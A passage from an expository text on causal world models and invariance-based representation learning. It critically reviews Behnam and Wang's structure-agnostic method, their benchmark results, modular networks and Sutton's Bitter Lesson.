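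Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extend the argument to agents whose actions change their surroundings. Here the environment stays the same and the goals vary. The agent observes the complete state of a finite environment and receives goals made up of as many as n steps. For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine the probability P of every transition from one state to another under each action, with an error of at most

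√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, that is 0.25 for goals with 10 steps and 0.07 for goals with 100. In the proof, the agent again chooses between two goals, and the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. An agent that pursues only immediate goals doesn't need such a model, because it can do perfectly well by knowing which action is more likely to succeed, even if it doesn't know how likely.

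This kind of world model contains less causal knowledge than a graph. It predicts the next state as a whole, so it has to capture the effects of actions but not which variables within a state influence which others. The term "world model" has several meanings. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) proposes defining causal world models by the tasks they are meant to support, then asking which of their parts can be determined from data.

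### The cost of enforcing the wrong invariance

Data from several environments can show which relations are stable, but many training methods hold fixed a relation chosen in advance. The running example shows the harm done by a wrong choice. Suppose average exposure is 1 higher at one of two equally large sites, and nothing else differs. A network computes a representation φ from exposure C and questionnaire score S, and predicts disease severity Y from φ. The table gives the best linear φ under three requirements.

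| Requirement | Best φ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Y is independent of the site, given φ | (C + S)/2 | 0.50 |
| φ is independent of the site, given Y | S | 0.69 |
| φ is independent of the site | S − C | 1.75 |

The correct requirement does not increase the error, because (C + S)/2 is the best predictor even without it. The requirement in the middle row removes exposure from the prediction. The last requirement keeps only the part of the score that exposure does not explain, and more than triples the error. If the sites had differed in their questionnaires instead, (C + S)/2 would have violated all three requirements.

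In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) use this difference to choose the requirement from data. Their method considers three causal structures and pairs each with one requirement.

| Structure | What causes what | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | The target causes the features | φ is independent of the environment, given Y |
| Confounded descendant | Features cause the target, and a hidden confounder influences the features | Y is independent of the environment, given φ |
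| Confounded outcome | Some features cause the target and others are its effects; a hidden confounder influences the target and its effects | φ is independent of the environment |

The analyst does not have to supply a graph, but the method still has a strong inductive bias because it assumes that one of these three structures is approximately right.

### Scoring violations and choosing softly

For each requirement, the method computes a violation score:

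1. If the requirement holds something fixed, predict the two quantities that should be independent from it, and keep the prediction errors.
2. For every pair of cases, measure how similar the two cases are in each quantity.
3. Give a high score if pairs that are similar in one quantity also tend to be similar in the other.

The score is a standard measure called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. With unlimited data and suitable similarity measures, it is zero exactly when the two quantities are independent.

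Let Vₖ be the score for structure k. The method gives each structure the weight

αₖ = exp(−βVₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−βVⱼ),

where β controls how decisive the choice is. Scores of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 lead to weights of 35%, 33% and 32% at β = 1, and 87%, 12% and 1% at β = 50. Training starts with a low β and raises it, so the network does not commit itself while its representation is still poor. On one kind of synthetic data, choosing the lowest score from the start reduced the share of correct choices from 89% to 80%.

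Training minimises a combination of the network's prediction loss in the worst training environments and a soft minimum of the three scores. The prediction loss is needed because a constant representation satisfies all three requirements but predicts nothing.

Behnam and Wang prove that the lowest score identifies the true structure as data accumulate, but the proof does not cover classification well. They assume that the errors from step 1 have the same distribution whichever value is held fixed. Suppose hospital A supplies 10% of the cases with one feature value and 50% of the cases with another. If hospital A is coded as 1 and the other hospital as 0, the errors are −0.1 or 0.9 in the first group and −0.5 or 0.5 in the second, so each error identifies its group. The errors for a yes-or-no target can also identify the group, in which case the two sets of errors are dependent and the score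 is positive even though the requirement holds.

The method also requires P(X), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) to vary across environments. If the inputs have the same distribution everywhere, every representation is independent of the environment, so the independence requirement cannot be tested. Behnam and Wang suggest checking for all three kinds of variation before training, and recommend ordinary training if there is none. On synthetic data with the confounded-descendant structure, the method chose correctly in 72% of runs with two environments, 89% with three and 97% with four.

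### Synthetic data and images

With three environments and 5,000 synthetic samples, the method identified each of the three structures at least 95% of the time. Behnam and Wang also generated data from three published causal graphs, two medical and one of proteins in cells. Across five tasks with 20 runs each, the method chose the right structure in 86 of 100 runs. None of these tasks had the anti-causal structure.

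The image results are harder to interpret. The table shows percentage accuracy in environments absent from training. CIRCE enforces the anti-causal requirement, and invariant risk minimization enforces the confounded-descendant requirement.

| Data | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimization | CIRCE | Behnam and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST (coloured digits) | 27.2 | 21.3 | 10.3 | 45.2 |
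| PACS (photos, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 62.2 | 62.2 | 61.4 | 64.3 |
| VLCS (photos from four collections) | 74.3 | 74.5 | 72.8 | 78.7 |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects in four styles) | 56.5 | 56.1 | 56.1 | 59.6 |

The task on Colored MNIST, the coloured digits from earlier, is to tell low digits from high ones. In the test, colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time. The best accuracy in this row, 45.2%, is still worse than guessing. Behnam and Wang attribute the poor result of invariant risk minimization to enforcing the wrong invariance, but this is doubtful because the environments differ only in how colour relates to the label. A representation of the digit's shape satisfies all three requirements, so none of them forces a network to give up useful information. CIRCE, which enforces the requirement that Behnam and Wang consider correct, did worst. The differences in accuracy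 probably have more to do with how hard each method is to train than with which requirement it enforces.

The gains on the other three datasets are consistent, but Behnam and Wang chose the penalty strength using accuracy in the test environment, which an analyst would not have. They also kept the underlying image network fixed. When they retrained it on PACS with photos as the test environment, ordinary training reached 95.1% and their method 95.0%. They point out that the network had already learned from similar photos, which left little room for improvement.

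On PACS, the method selected the confounded-descendant structure when the test images were photos or cartoons, and the anti-causal one when they were paintings or sketches. Behnam and Wang take this as a sign that the method responds to the data. But the relation between an object and a picture of it presumably does not depend on which pictures a researcher holds out for testing. If a single structure holds throughout, at least two of the four selections are wrong. Their test also rejected all three requirements in each case, so they describe the selected structure as the closest available one, not the true one.

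### When none of the structures is right

Behnam and Wang also simulated feedback between X and Y, which none of the three structures allows. When X and Y influenced each other equally, the method gave the anti-causal and confounded-descendant structures a weight of about 0.42 each. Its accuracy in a new environment was 73.9%, compared with 61.2% for ordinary training. In a separate set of runs, the soft weights were also more accurate than choosing a single structure (72.4% compared with 68.6%). As the environments became more alike, the advantage over ordinary training shrank from 13 points to 7.

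Here a soft preference limits the damage from a wrong assumption. The built-in warning for data that fit none of the structures was less reliable. It worked when one direction was somewhat stronger than the other, but when they were equally strong, it gave a p-value of 0.18, which would not have alerted an analyst.

### Learned modules

A designer can also build in the assumption that causal structure is sparse without specifying the links. Goyal and Bengio propose dividing a network into modules that each learn their own rule. An attention mechanism selects which modules exchange information, and only a few do so at a time. If the modules match the mechanisms of the world, an intervention should require changing only a few modules, and the network can reuse the rest in new combinations.

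Some of the controlled experiments support this. Modular networks did best on Ke and colleagues' larger systems of coloured blocks, and the graph that Scherrer and colleagues estimated from interventions was nearly as useful as the true one.

But a network's modules may not match the true causal mechanisms. Modules for P(C) and P(Y | C) fit observational data as well as modules for P(Y) and P(C | Y), and Le Priol and colleagues found that the wrong pair can even adapt faster to a distribution shift. Causal foundation models that infer a graph have the same limit.

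### The bitter lesson and its limits

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues against building expert knowledge into AI systems, because general methods that benefit from more computing power have repeatedly overtaken methods based on such knowledge. Chess programs won through massive search, and Go programs through search and self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that relied on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In his view, expert knowledge usually helped at first but later held back progress, so he would build in only general methods for discovering structure, above all search and learning.

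This is a serious argument when applied to causal graphs. Graphs take work to draw, contain mistakes and become less useful as data accumulate. On real tabular datasets, models that use every feature have outperformed those restricted to known causes.

Sutton's examples from games, however, involve a learner that can intervene. A Go program can try any move and observe the result, as often as its computing power allows. A model trained on hospital records cannot test how surgery would have affected the patients who chose medication. More computing power can improve its fit to the records, but both models that omit age, with surgery effects of 67 and −33 points, already fit them perfectly. Choosing between them requires an experiment, a record of age or an assumption.

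Ghosh's simulations of learners that can act give some support to both sides. Letting agents act at random more often helped far more than any mask did, which favours Sutton's view. But in some environments, a mask still reduced the error considerably when nearly all actions were random.
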